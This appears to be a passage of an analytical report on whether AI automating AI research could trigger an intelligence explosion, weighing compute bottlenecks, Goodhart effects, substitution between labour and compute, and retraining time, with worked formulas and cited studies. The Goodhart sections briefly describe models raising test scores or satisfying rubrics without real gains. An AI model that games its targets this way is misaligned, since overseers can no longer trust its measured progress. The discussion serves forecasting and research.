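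The history of chips shows that a technology can help improve itself for decades without causing runaway progress. But people made the important design decisions, and each generation of chips needed new factories, whereas a software-driven intelligence explosion would depend on neither. AI research at the end of 2026 still depends on people's decisions, so the history of chips may be a better guide to the present than to a fully automated laboratory.

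Lambert cites AutoML, a more recent example from AI itself. This software automatically searched for better model designs and settings, and many researchers were excited about it during Lambert's doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, but it never changed Lambert's job. Lambert expects language models to do more than AutoML did, and they already handle a much wider range of research work. AutoML's disappointing record is a good reason to distrust hype, but it is weak evidence about how far the newer tools will go.

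Narayanan uses software engineering as a precedent. Many companies and teams have roughly reached the point where AI writes nearly all their code. By Narayanan's account, they still need engineers, they release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether their users are better off. Many people had expected such companies' output to grow enormously and their engineers to become obsolete. AI companies might turn faster coding into progress more easily, since they can test a new model against benchmarks without waiting for customers to change how they work. But they would still have to decide what to build, and Narayanan expects humans to remain the bottleneck there.

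### Whether progress has already accelerated

One of Naam's arguments in September 2026 was that there were no signs of acceleration, but later evidence contradicts this. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for most of the increase. Some of the data behind that estimate are secret. But the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who also doubt that an explosion is likely, agree that progress has sped up. According to Smith, they find that each unit of progress has required more resources, and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

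The pace of AI research could double even if half the work were not automated, but a doubling could also be an early stage of the acceleration that Chan and colleagues describe. A doubling therefore would not settle whether the speed-up will remain modest. Naam's more important claim, that the loop is too weak to sustain itself, could still be right. The evidence against it would be much stronger if the pace kept rising without a matching rise in spending on chips and staff.

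Lambert's prediction that 2026 would feel like a huge step has held up well, but the rest of the forecast covers a few years that have barely begun. Even after those years, it will be hard to judge whether progress was "more linear than exponential," because Lambert does not say what to measure. Steady progress that is exponential in effective compute can look nearly linear on an index built from benchmark scores.

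Kapoor and colleagues published their forecast on 10 November, so little evidence has accumulated since. They plan to repeat their tests of open-ended research regularly with better models. If expert reviewers start to accept the agents' papers, the critics will lose one of their best reasons for thinking that people will keep doing a large part of the work.

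## The case that narrow abilities would speed up and general ability would not

Both positions so far treat AI's ability as a single quantity, which automated research would raise quickly or slowly. On the third view, automated research would speed up progress only on things that a computer can measure. No program can check whether a company should enter a new market, for instance, so AI would get better at that kind of work at roughly today's pace. Research could therefore speed up as sharply as Chan and colleagues describe and still do little to bring AGI closer. In the first section's example, AGI would still be 5.3 years away however good AI became at coding.

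### The Goodhart singularity

Goodhart's law holds that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. If a government judges schools by exam results, teachers teach to the exam and results rise faster than learning does. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) expects the same of AI that improves itself inside a data centre: its test scores would rise sharply, but much of the gain would disappear outside the laboratory. Reed is writing about superintelligence in every field, which is a higher bar than AGI, but most of the argument concerns how AI becomes good at a task in the first place, so it applies to expert-level work too.

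Reed starts from the claim that AI gets good at what it practises. That would explain why models could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam and still lose at noughts and crosses. It would also explain how companies train them. Mechanize, a firm that builds practice tasks for AI, says each task takes an engineer a week to build and is meant to fix a single failure in a leading model. If practice on a few tasks taught general skill, companies would have less reason to buy fixes one at a time. Automated engineers could presumably build these tasks much faster, but they would still need to know what counts as success.

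Reed argues that AI companies lack suitable material to train AI on for most kinds of work. The internet has plenty of writing about negotiation, for instance, but few records of the steps people took when they negotiated. Code is an exception because the text of a program is the program itself. Reed compares training AI for other jobs to teaching a chess computer from commentary instead of games.

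Reed argues that algorithms able to learn from fewer examples wouldn't help with most tasks, because no relevant examples exist. That seems too strong, since businesses keep many records and people can demonstrate their work. Reed accepts that an AI company could build factories and record the workers, but expects this to be slow and expensive.

Reed doubts that AI researchers could tell whether a simulation for training AI resembled a job they did not yet understand. Even in coding, Reed notes, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a well-known test. Some information also doesn't exist until somebody acts, so a simulator can't include it. For example, customers reveal what they want by buying or refusing to buy, a point Reed takes from the economist Friedrich Hayek.

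Reed concludes that companies will have to put AI to work throughout the economy and learn from the results, which takes time. The argument is weakest on AI that learns on the job. Such a system could be deployed knowing little about a trade and learn it within weeks. Reed doubts that anyone could develop one without a varied set of real problems on which to compare versions. But researchers can measure how quickly a model learns an unfamiliar game or programming language, and people learn professions that did not exist when their brains evolved. A good enough learner would still need some real work to learn from, but perhaps not much.

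Maier, Maier and David (2025) make a more formal case about Goodhart's law in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. They argue that errors in the training process guarantee systematic deviations from the objective developers intended. That alone would not stop general progress, just as pupils who cram for an exam still learn something. Reed's argument holds only if the deviation becomes so large that higher scores bring almost no real gain.

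### A feedback loop that leaves general ability behind

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) expresses a similar idea in equations. Its model separates the narrow ability AI uses to improve algorithms from the broad ability that makes it useful in the wider economy. Better algorithms raise both, but only narrow ability helps to find the next improvement. The feedback loop can therefore keep accelerating regardless of what happens to broad ability.

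In the notation used earlier for a fully automated loop, algorithmic efficiency A grows at a rate proportional to A^(λ−β). Suppose that a 1% rise in A raises broad ability by *m* per cent. If *m* never changed, broad ability would accelerate along with the algorithms. But *m* might shrink as A rises, in proportion to A^(−δ), where δ (delta) describes how quickly the benefit fades. Then

growth rate of broad ability = constant × A^(λ−β−δ)

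Broad ability speeds up only if λ − β is greater than δ. Suppose, with invented values, that λ − β = 0.3 and δ = 0.4. Once algorithmic efficiency has doubled ten times, it is growing eight times as fast as it was at the start, but broad ability is growing only half as fast as it was at the start.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest one reason why the benefit might fade. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems, so more computing power alone could make AI better than people at tuning algorithms, while a shortage of data held it back elsewhere. Nobody has measured δ for broad ability. Cunningham and colleagues' best guess is that δ is close to zero for ability as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), because scores have risen steadily with each multiplication of training compute. But Epoch AI builds that index from benchmarks, so it could miss the abilities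 in dispute.

They call the clean division between narrow and general ability a strong simplification. They expect a narrow acceleration to include much of mathematics and software, and perhaps computational chemistry, while messier fields progress slowly. They think a self-sustaining narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. They published this in September 2026, and OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem the following month, which fits what they expected for mathematics. Whether they were also right about messier fields depends on whether work there has lagged.

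### Growth spurts

Even narrow progress could stall. Cunningham and colleagues consider a case in which training a model involves two necessary processes, and AI can improve the algorithm for only one of them. If the compute costs of the two processes add up, then

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

where A is overall efficiency, A₁ is the efficiency of the process that AI cannot improve and A₂ is the efficiency of the process that it can. Each fraction is an amount of compute, so the equation just says that the total bill is the sum of two smaller bills. Suppose that each process uses 50 units of compute at first, and that A₁ stays fixed.

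| Number of times A₂ has doubled | Compute for the process AI improves | Total compute | Overall efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 25 | 75 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 12.5 | 62.5 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 56.3 | 1.78 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 51.6 | 1.94 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 50.05 | 2.00 |

The first doubling raises overall efficiency by 33% and the tenth by about 0.1%. Amdahl's law applies here too, with compute in place of researchers' time. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. While it lasted, it could look much like the start of an intelligence explosion.

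The size of a spurt depends on how much of the total resource use AI can reduce. If the process AI improves had used 99 of the 100 units, overall efficiency could have risen a hundredfold before stalling. In the first section's example, a one-off doubling of efficiency today would bring AGI about three months closer, and a one-off hundredfold gain about 1.8 years closer.

A spurt can also end because an algorithm is nearly as good as it can get. Their example is a kernel, the low-level code that carries out a chip's basic calculations. A kernel that already runs at 50% efficiency can at most double in speed. Other algorithms have had much more room to improve. By their figures, the compute needed to match GPT-2's performance at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

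Proponents of this view expect AI to help most where testing an idea takes few resources, such as in making a finished model run faster. Testing a new model design takes far more. An early speedup in the less demanding work would continue only if AI also became useful for the more demanding tests.

### How general ability could catch up

One reply is that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to other work. A model that has learned to notice mistakes in a proof might also notice them in a business plan. Another reply, which Cunningham and colleagues raise themselves, is that faster research could find the missing methods. A narrow system pursuing higher benchmark scores might discover how to learn from very few examples and keep learning while in use, which would quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress.

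Researchers are already looking for ways to train models on work that a program can't mark. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) explains that a request may have many good answers, and that an answer may satisfy one part of the request and fail another. Recent attempts have language models grade answers against a rubric, a written list of requirements. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) uses reference texts to extend checkable rewards to open-ended writing. The earlier methods it discusses dealt with answers of about ten words. These methods give AI more to practise on, but a model can learn to satisfy a rubric without doing good work.

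In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) agree with Reed that a missing training signal makes AI's abilities uneven, but they look for that signal elsewhere. They propose that AI lacks brain functions that are hard to infer from behaviour alone, including lifelong learning, social reasoning and metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking). If they are right, deploying AI across the economy might not supply what is missing. Large sets of brain data might, but nobody has collected them yet, and faster software research alone would not produce them.

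### Evidence on carry-over

*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled test on a small language model. The researchers trained one copy on 5,000 competition mathematics problems and rewarded it when a program confirmed the answer. They trained another on 5,000 open-ended chat requests, with rewards from a separate model that predicts which answers people prefer. They tested both copies on mathematics, coding and conversation. A model's conversation score is the percentage of comparisons it won against a reference model.

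| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Coding (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Checkable mathematics | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Open-ended chat | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

The copy trained on mathematics improved greatly at coding, although its problems included almost no programming, and it also improved at conversation. But its gain was only 45% as large as the chat-trained copy's on one conversation test and 71% as large on the other. Training on more checkable questions did not seem to close the gap, since a model that other researchers had trained on 46 times as many scored about the same in conversation.

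Chat training improved mathematics almost as much as mathematics training did, so carry-over in the opposite direction was nearly complete. This suggests that companies could train on open-ended work directly if they had a good judge of it. The judge in this experiment had learned from a large stock of human preferences about chat, and no comparable stock exists for, say, decisions about which research programme to fund. Short conversations with a small model are also very different from months of research, so the experiment shows that carry-over can be partial but not how large it is in the best systems.

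Tests of leading models also support this view. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) answers "no", based on early results from a test called InnovationEval. The reviewers who rejected AI agents' research papers for Kapoor and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion.

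These results show that AI is worse at open-ended work, but the third position is about how fast AI is improving. If no design is useful this year, that is little evidence of whether the next models will produce one useful design or fifty. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast as before does measure speed, but only on well-specified tasks, so it is equally consistent with a narrow acceleration and with the beginning of a general one.

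### What result would decide the matter

A decisive test would compare how quickly several generations of models improved at checkable and open-ended work. The tasks would have to be unlike anything the models had practised, and experts would judge the open-ended work without knowing which model had produced it. If progress doubled in speed on both kinds of work, it would be hard to argue that general ability was still improving at its old pace. The third position would look much stronger if open-ended work kept improving at the old rate through several generations.

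In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan agreed on a similar test in 2025, though they expect very different futures. Narayanan said that substantial carry-over from games to open-ended tasks would count against the idea that the outside world limits the speed of AI development. Cotra pointed out that the test is hard for outsiders to run because they don't know what a company has trained its models on, so they can't tell whether a skill carried over or was trained directly. AI companies could run the test themselves, or let an evaluator such as METR inspect the training data.

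Reed's version needs a stricter test, in which a company improves a model without any new data from the outside world and then gives it a real job. Reed borrows an example from the blogger Scott Alexander, who thinks the only informative test of whether AI can run a restaurant is to have it open one.

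## Whether compute for experiments limits the speed-up

AI researchers mostly find out whether an idea works by training models with it, which takes chips. If a company's chips are already busy, a million automated researchers could have plenty of ideas and no chips to test them on. Tom Davidson thinks a software-driven intelligence explosion is plausible, but he calls this the best objection to it.

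### Why ideas need testing

Researchers try ideas on small models first, but the results may not hold for large ones. Epoch AI cites a researcher who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as saying that many changes look good at small scale but not at large scale. Other ideas help only in large models. Teaching GPT-2 to reason step by step would probably have been a waste of time, but the technique became very important for models the size of GPT-4.

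This testing uses most of the computing power that companies devote to research. Epoch AI compared OpenAI's reported spending on compute in 2024 with the estimated cost of training the models it released. The final training runs accounted for about 10% of research compute, and the rest went to experiments, generating training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found the same pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies that had published their accounts before listing on the stock market. Final runs took 22.6% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. Experiments probably account for a somewhat smaller share of the actual calculations than of the spending, because they tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do.

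*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) measured, rather than estimated, the chip time that went into Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Development took 82.2% of the 8.34 million hours, up from about 50% for the institute's earlier models. The share rose because training now has more stages, and researchers have to try out data and settings for each one.

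Companies spend heavily on experiments, but they might manage with fewer. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute researchers needed to develop 36 ideas used to train two leading open models. About half the ideas took no more compute than training GPT-2 did in 2019. The researchers who invented the transformer ran all their experiments on single machines with eight chips. Nine of the 36 ideas took almost no compute, many because they did the same calculations more efficiently and researchers could check the result without training a model.

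Barnett counted only the experiments reported in the papers that introduced the ideas, so the count leaves out failed attempts and most of the later tests on large models, which may have used far more compute. Among ideas that needed a significant amount of compute, the amount required also grew about 2.5-fold a year.

### How far labour can replace compute

Economists have a standard formula for how well one input can stand in for another. Applied to AI research, it is

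R = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here R is how much research gets done, K is experiment compute and L is research labour, each measured as a multiple of its present level. The weight γ (gamma) describes how much compute matters relative to labour at the start. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), describes how easily compute and labour can replace each other.

Suppose labour rises 100-fold, experiment compute stays fixed and the two have equal weight. If σ is 2, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is one half, so the formula averages the square roots of the two inputs and squares the result. The square roots are 1 and 10, their average is 5.5, and research rises about 30-fold. If σ is 0.5, the exponent is −1, so the formula averages the reciprocals and takes the reciprocal of the result. The average of 1 and 1/100 is 0.505, so research only rises about 2-fold.

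The formula divides by zero at σ = 1, but its limit there is K^γ × L^(1−γ), which gives a tenfold rise. At σ = 0, research needs the two inputs in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers, so the extra labour has no effect.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 10,000 times | Unlimited labour | Years to AGI with 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3× | 30× | 2,550× | no limit | 0.4 |
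| 1 | 3.2× | 10× | 100× | no limit | 1.1 |
| 0.83 | 2.8× | 6× | 15× | 32× | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2× | 2× | 2× | 3.7 |
| 0 | 1× | 1× | 1× | 1× | 5.3 |

The last column uses the first section's invented example, in which AGI is 5.3 years away at the present pace. It assumes that software research speeds up today by the factor in the "100 times" column and that training compute grows as before.

Equal weights are a convenient assumption and may overstate labour's contribution to research. At σ = 1, a company that gets the most research from its budget spends on each input in proportion to its weight. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models. If labour has a weight of one third, multiplying it by 100 raises research 4.6-fold instead of tenfold.

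The value of σ also changes the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) replaced labour with R in the equation for algorithmic efficiency and held the stock of chips fixed. If σ is above 1, the condition is still that r must exceed 1. If σ is 1, only labour's share of the research grows with the AI workforce, and with equal weights r must exceed 2. If σ is below 1, research eventually reaches a ceiling, after which progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

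Research could still speed up a lot before reaching a ceiling set by compute. At σ = 0.83, unlimited labour would make research 32 times as fast, which is more than enough to bring AGI much closer even if the acceleration later faded.

### What companies' spending reveals

Nobody has measured σ for AI research directly. Whitfill and Wu tried to infer it from how companies responded as compute became cheaper relative to researchers. A company that can easily replace people with compute will respond by buying much more compute per researcher. A company that needs the two in fixed proportions will leave the ratio alone. For a company that minimises its costs, the formula implies

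ln(K/L) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

and σ is the slope of the line. Whitfill and Wu estimated it from 27 data points, one per company per year, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek at various times between 2014 and 2024. They got 2.58. On that estimate, when researchers became twice as expensive relative to compute, companies used about six times as much compute per employee. Labour and compute would then be strong substitutes, and a shortage of chips would do little to stop an intelligence explosion.

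They then tried a second version in which the input is the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models. They defined it as

E = x × K ÷ T

where T is training compute and x describes how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller tests. If they can learn what they need from an experiment a thousandth the size of the largest training run, x is 1,000.

This reversed the result. Compute became cheaper, but the largest models grew so quickly that the price of a near-full-size experiment rose faster than wages. Companies nevertheless spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, as people do with heating when its price rises, because they can't do without it. The second version gave σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour is useless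 without more large experiments.

The data are poor. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute over time, so they took a press report that OpenAI had spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. An error in the ratio would not matter if the true ratio were constant, but at the Allen Institute it changed more than fourfold between generations of models. The assumption is a particular problem for the second version, because a constant ratio means the number of near-full-size experiments never changes. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate "could be badly wrong". They also had to guess many of the wages and which chips each company used.

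Their checks on the first version gave values from 0.89 to 2.77. The lowest, which is below the threshold of 1, came from a different way of calculating the price of compute. A value that close to 1 would hardly limit the speed-up in practice, since the ceiling with equal weights would be more than 300-fold. The second version's values were near or below zero in every check. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

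### Whether experiments must grow with the largest models

The two versions differ in how large they assume an experiment must be to be useful. In the first, an experiment of a given size stays useful however large the best models become. Better algorithms then relieve the shortage of compute, because a company that doubles its algorithmic efficiency can train twice as many test models of the same ability on the same chips.

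In the second version, useful experiments need models that become more capable as the largest model does. Better algorithms improve both equally, so a company with a fixed stock of chips could not run more useful experiments by improving its software.

Experiments have used more compute over time, but their growth has been slower than that of the models they were meant to improve. The compute needed to develop a new idea grew about 2.5-fold a year in Barnett's data, while the largest training runs grew four- to fivefold. If that reflects what researchers needed, it is too pessimistic to assume that experiments must grow as fast as the largest training runs. But it may instead reflect what researchers chose to publish, since the tests on the largest models happen inside companies.

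In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Davidson argues that a shortage of near-full-size experiments has not held back algorithmic progress. Over the preceding decade, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer and fewer such experiments, yet Davidson sees no sign that progress slowed. But each company is limited by how many of these experiments it can run itself, and for leading companies that number may not have fallen. At the Allen Institute, development at first used about as much compute as the final training runs, and later more than four times as much.

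AI could also reduce the compute each experiment needs. Whitfill and Wu hold x fixed, which assumes that AI systems are no better than people at extrapolating from small tests. If AI learned to get the same information from experiments a tenth the size, the company could run ten times as many on the same chips, and research could go up to ten times as fast even with σ at zero. How likely this is depends on whether AI can learn to choose and interpret experiments well.

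### Davidson's case for a high ceiling

Sceptics often take values of σ from economists' estimates of how well workers can replace machines and buildings in the rest of the economy. Davidson reports that these estimates range from about 0.45 to 0.87. With equal weights, those values imply a maximum pace of AI research between 2 and 100 times the present pace. An estimate of about 0.7 for American manufacturing implies a maximum of roughly six times the present pace.

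Forethought's note gives several reasons to think these figures are too low for AI research. In the studies behind the figures, the ratio of labour to capital typically varied by a factor of about two. Automated research could change it by a factor of thousands or more, and nobody has tested the formula over anything like that range.

The studies also compare larger workforces with smaller ones, whereas AI workers would become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. In a survey the note cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at an AI company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times as fast, which equals the manufacturing ceiling without any extra people or superhuman ability.

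Davidson also argues that companies would reorganise. Economists estimate higher values of σ over longer periods, perhaps because businesses need time to find ways of working that suit a new mix of inputs. A factory that suddenly had ten times as many workers would at first have nothing for most of them to do. AI workers that think quickly might reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks. They could design experiments more carefully, run smaller ones, stop failures early and tune every piece of software the company uses, whereas a washing-machine factory has few comparable options. Researchers can also improve AI without large experiments, by improving the tools around a model or the data it learns from.

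On these grounds, Davidson finds a maximum speed-up below tenfold implausible and thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. These are informed guesses, based on conversations with AI researchers and on imagining what they could do with unlimited help. As Davidson acknowledges, no measurement rules out a low maximum speed-up.

According to the note, the exact value within this range also makes little difference until labour has grown by a factor of about 100,000. Under the formula, however, a thousand times the labour makes research 32 times as fast at σ = 1 but only ten times as fast at σ = 0.83. Both are large speed-ups for forecasting AGI, but a threefold difference early on matters a good deal when judging whether the feedback loop will sustain itself.

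### Which input is scarce today

All of these ceilings assume that labour and compute are currently in balance. A reader's reply to Davidson's note objected that the ceilings depend heavily on this assumption. For an AI company with today's chips and a single, slow researcher, the formula with a low σ and equal weights would imply that a billion geniuses could only double or quadruple the pace of research. That is absurd, because such a company is mainly short of labour. One has to know which input is holding research back before using the formula.

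If the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour (σ) is 0.5, unlimited labour doubles the pace of research when the two inputs are balanced. It makes research 11 times as fast if a company has ten times as much compute as would balance its labour, but only 10% faster if the company has a tenth as much.

Some historical evidence supports the objection. Experiment compute has grown much faster than the number of researchers. If the two were poor substitutes, and in balance ten years ago, researchers should now be very scarce and extra compute nearly worthless. Yet companies pay enormous sums for both. It would be an odd coincidence if the inputs had come into balance just as AI began to supply the labour. But there is no such coincidence to explain if the input that matters is the number of near-full-size experiments, because that has grown far less than compute.

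The reply also uses a version of Chan and colleagues' thought experiment about a company with much slower researchers. It argues that if falling below today's level would do so much harm, it seems strange that rising above it should do so little good. But the formula allows both when compute is a severe bottleneck. At σ = 0.5, with balanced inputs, cutting labour to a tenth reduces the pace to 18% of what it was, while ten times the labour raises it by only 80%. At σ = 1, the same cut reduces the pace to 32%.

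Recent figures suggest that AI research is moving towards a shortage of chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months (quoted by Cunningham and colleagues). The worked examples hold experiment compute fixed while AI labour multiplies, but running more agents leaves fewer chips for experiments unless a company gets more chips or reduces the compute each agent uses. This would help explain why, in the figures Naam cites, the use of AI grew so much faster than the number of experiments.

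Companies are buying more chips. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. These purchases ease the shortage, but only as fast as manufacturers can supply chips, which is slower than software can improve.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Even if a company could run unlimited experiments, it might need larger training runs to benefit from what it discovered. For example, the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design grew with the size of the training run (see the first section). Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that most of the progress credited to better algorithms comes from improvements that, like the transformer, help more in larger training runs.

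"On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI" investigates the sources of a gain reported in an earlier study, which estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The researchers took a small modern model and undid individual improvements to measure the effect of each. Together, all the changes they tested, including the move from LSTMs to transformers, made training 7.9 times more efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped. Even after the researchers added other people's figures for changes they had not tested, the total was far short of 22,000.

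They then trained both designs at a range of sizes and extended the trends to the amounts of compute in use in 2023. At that scale they could account for a gain of 3,360-fold:

| Source of the gain | Gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| Replacing LSTMs with early transformers | 352× |
| A better split of compute between model size and data | 3.7× |
| Everything else they included | 2.6× |

The first two sources supplied 88% of the gain, measured in doublings, but both helped small training runs much less. In those runs, a decade of algorithmic progress may have produced only about a 20-fold gain, less than the improvement in chips over the same period.

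If this is right, researchers found a couple of very good ideas that helped more as companies built bigger models, rather than a steady stream of improvements each worth a fixed factor. The apparent rate of progress also depends on the baseline. In one of Gundlach and colleagues' examples, a series of ever-larger transformers seems to gain 63% in efficiency every year when compared with an LSTM, but nothing when compared with a simpler transformer.

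Faster research would therefore speed up only part of the growth in algorithmic efficiency. In the first section's example, a tenfold speed-up of software research brings AGI in 1.1 years. If instead 88% of the yearly efficiency gain comes from training larger models, and only the remaining 12% goes ten times as fast, AGI is 3.6 years away. This example somewhat overstates the limit, because researchers had to invent the transformer before they could scale it up, and faster research might find its successor sooner.

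The evidence has large gaps. The biggest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the numbers a model learns), thousands of times fewer than leading models. Epoch AI points out that an earlier version of the study extrapolated its trends across five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues did not run experiments on training data, and their study stops at 2023, before companies began training models to reason. In the year before Epoch AI's February 2026 review, models improved a great deal without much growth in training compute, which fits Epoch's view that much recent progress comes from better data. If better data helps at any scale, AI researchers could keep improving the data with the chips they already have.

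Cunningham and colleagues accept that gains have depended on scale but question what would happen if chips stopped growing. They compare two simple models of how capable an AI system is:

C = A × T

C = min(A, T) × T

where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. In the first, better algorithms always help. In the second, they help only as long as there is enough compute to exploit them. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 increases C from 1,000 to 10,000, and raising it again to 1,000 achieves nothing.

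The past may resemble the second model because companies expected to have more compute every year and looked for algorithms that would suit it. They had little reason to look for methods that made the most of small training runs. A company whose supply of chips had stopped growing, or an AI system told to improve itself on a fixed supply, would look for such methods, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. It is unknown whether many are left to find, and Epoch AI suspects they are hard to find, because nobody has found them yet.

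The Epoch AI review concludes that an intelligence explosion is less likely than its author had thought, but still possible. It gives about a 15% chance of a 100,000-fold gain from software in a single year. Davidson's note puts the chance of a gain that size without new hardware at 10–40%, so the two estimates overlap even though the writers argue for different sides.

### Experiments that could settle the matter

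More theory is unlikely to help much while nobody knows σ. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), a theoretical paper, notes that a shortage of compute for experiments could slow progress, but leaves a full treatment to future research.

A better approach would be a trial in which an AI company gives research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compares how much each team improves a model. Random assignment would solve the main problem with data on past spending, which is that companies buy compute and hire people for many reasons at once. Whitfill and Wu plan trials of this sort. Cunningham and colleagues warn that these would be expensive and suggest varying the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. An even cheaper option would be to ask the company's managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice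 the compute, or both.

The competing views would be hard to tell apart with the survey. With equal weights, doubling the labour raises research by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 46% if σ is 2, and no manager can guess that precisely. A hundredfold increase in labour multiplies research by 2 if σ is 0.5 and by 30 if σ is 2. Companies can't hire a hundred times as many people for a trial, but they can run a hundred times as many AI agents, so Cunningham and colleagues' cheaper trial may also be the more informative one. Its result would apply only to agents as good as those in the trial.

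Other experiments could test whether findings from small models apply to larger ones. Researchers could develop ideas under a tight compute budget, then test the best ones in much larger training runs and count how many still worked. They could also train the same model on data from different years to see how much of the progress came from the data. The Epoch AI review recommends repeating Gundlach and colleagues' work with more compute, because a shortage of compute led them to use such small models.

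Only a few companies have enough chips for the largest of these tests. They may not need to run all of them, because they already try ideas on small models before using them in big ones. Their records should show how often the small tests were right about the big models, and whether that has changed as the models have grown.

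## Training time, parallel work and the supply of chips

Even a company with enough chips for every experiment would have to wait for its models to train. It would also have to find useful work for millions of automated researchers at the same time, and it would eventually want more chips than the world's factories can make. Better AI could ease these constraints, but each comes partly from physical processes or from work that has to be done in sequence.

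### Waiting for models to train

If a training run takes three months, and each model helps to design the next, a company can finish at most four generations a year. In the first section's tenfold case, where AGI is 1.1 years away, that leaves time for about four runs. For software to improve that fast, each generation's methods would have to be about 16 times as efficient as those of the one before, compared with 1.3 times at the present pace. The AI doing the research would also stay the same for three months at a time.

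Training runs have been getting longer, not shorter. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the time leading language models spend in training had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expected this to stop around 2027, when runs reach about nine months, because a company that starts a run later can use better chips and better methods. In a simple model of that trade-off,

longest worthwhile run in years = 1 ÷ (ln *a* + ln *h*)

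where *a* is the yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency and *h* is the yearly growth in computing power per dollar. Epoch AI's figures of 3 and 1.35 give 8.6 months. If software research went three times as fast, the formula would give 3.3 months, and at ten times as fast it would give 32 days. Companies would therefore want shorter runs as research sped up, and would have to pay for them with some of their gains in efficiency.

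Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much retraining would slow the acceleration. Its middle estimate is that software efficiency has to double five times before the pace of software research doubles. A company that has to retrain its models needs a sixth doubling to train an equally good model in half the time. Progress still accelerates, but each doubling of the pace takes about 20% longer. The delay is proportionally larger if the feedback loop is strong, because adding one doubling to two is a bigger increase than adding one to five. Applying the same rule of one extra doubling to Chan and colleagues' calculation would lengthen the time to reach a tenfold pace from 17 months to about 23.

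This assumes that companies shorten their training runs gradually as research speeds up. Forethought also modelled a sudden change. In that scenario, the first AI able to do all AI research has just finished a 100-day training run, and software is already improving about ten times as fast as today. The company then uses half of its training compute for research and half to keep training that AI. The table gives the number of months until efficiency becomes infinite in Forethought's model.

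| Doublings of efficiency needed to double the pace of research | No retraining | Retraining, if the first run took 100 days | Retraining, if the first run took 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

The last row also assumes that software initially improves more than twice as fast as in the other two rows. Forethought concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months unless training runs have already shrunk to a month or less, or AI can improve a lot without full retraining. The spreadsheet assumes the company can keep adding to an existing model. A company that had to train each model from scratch would probably wait longer.

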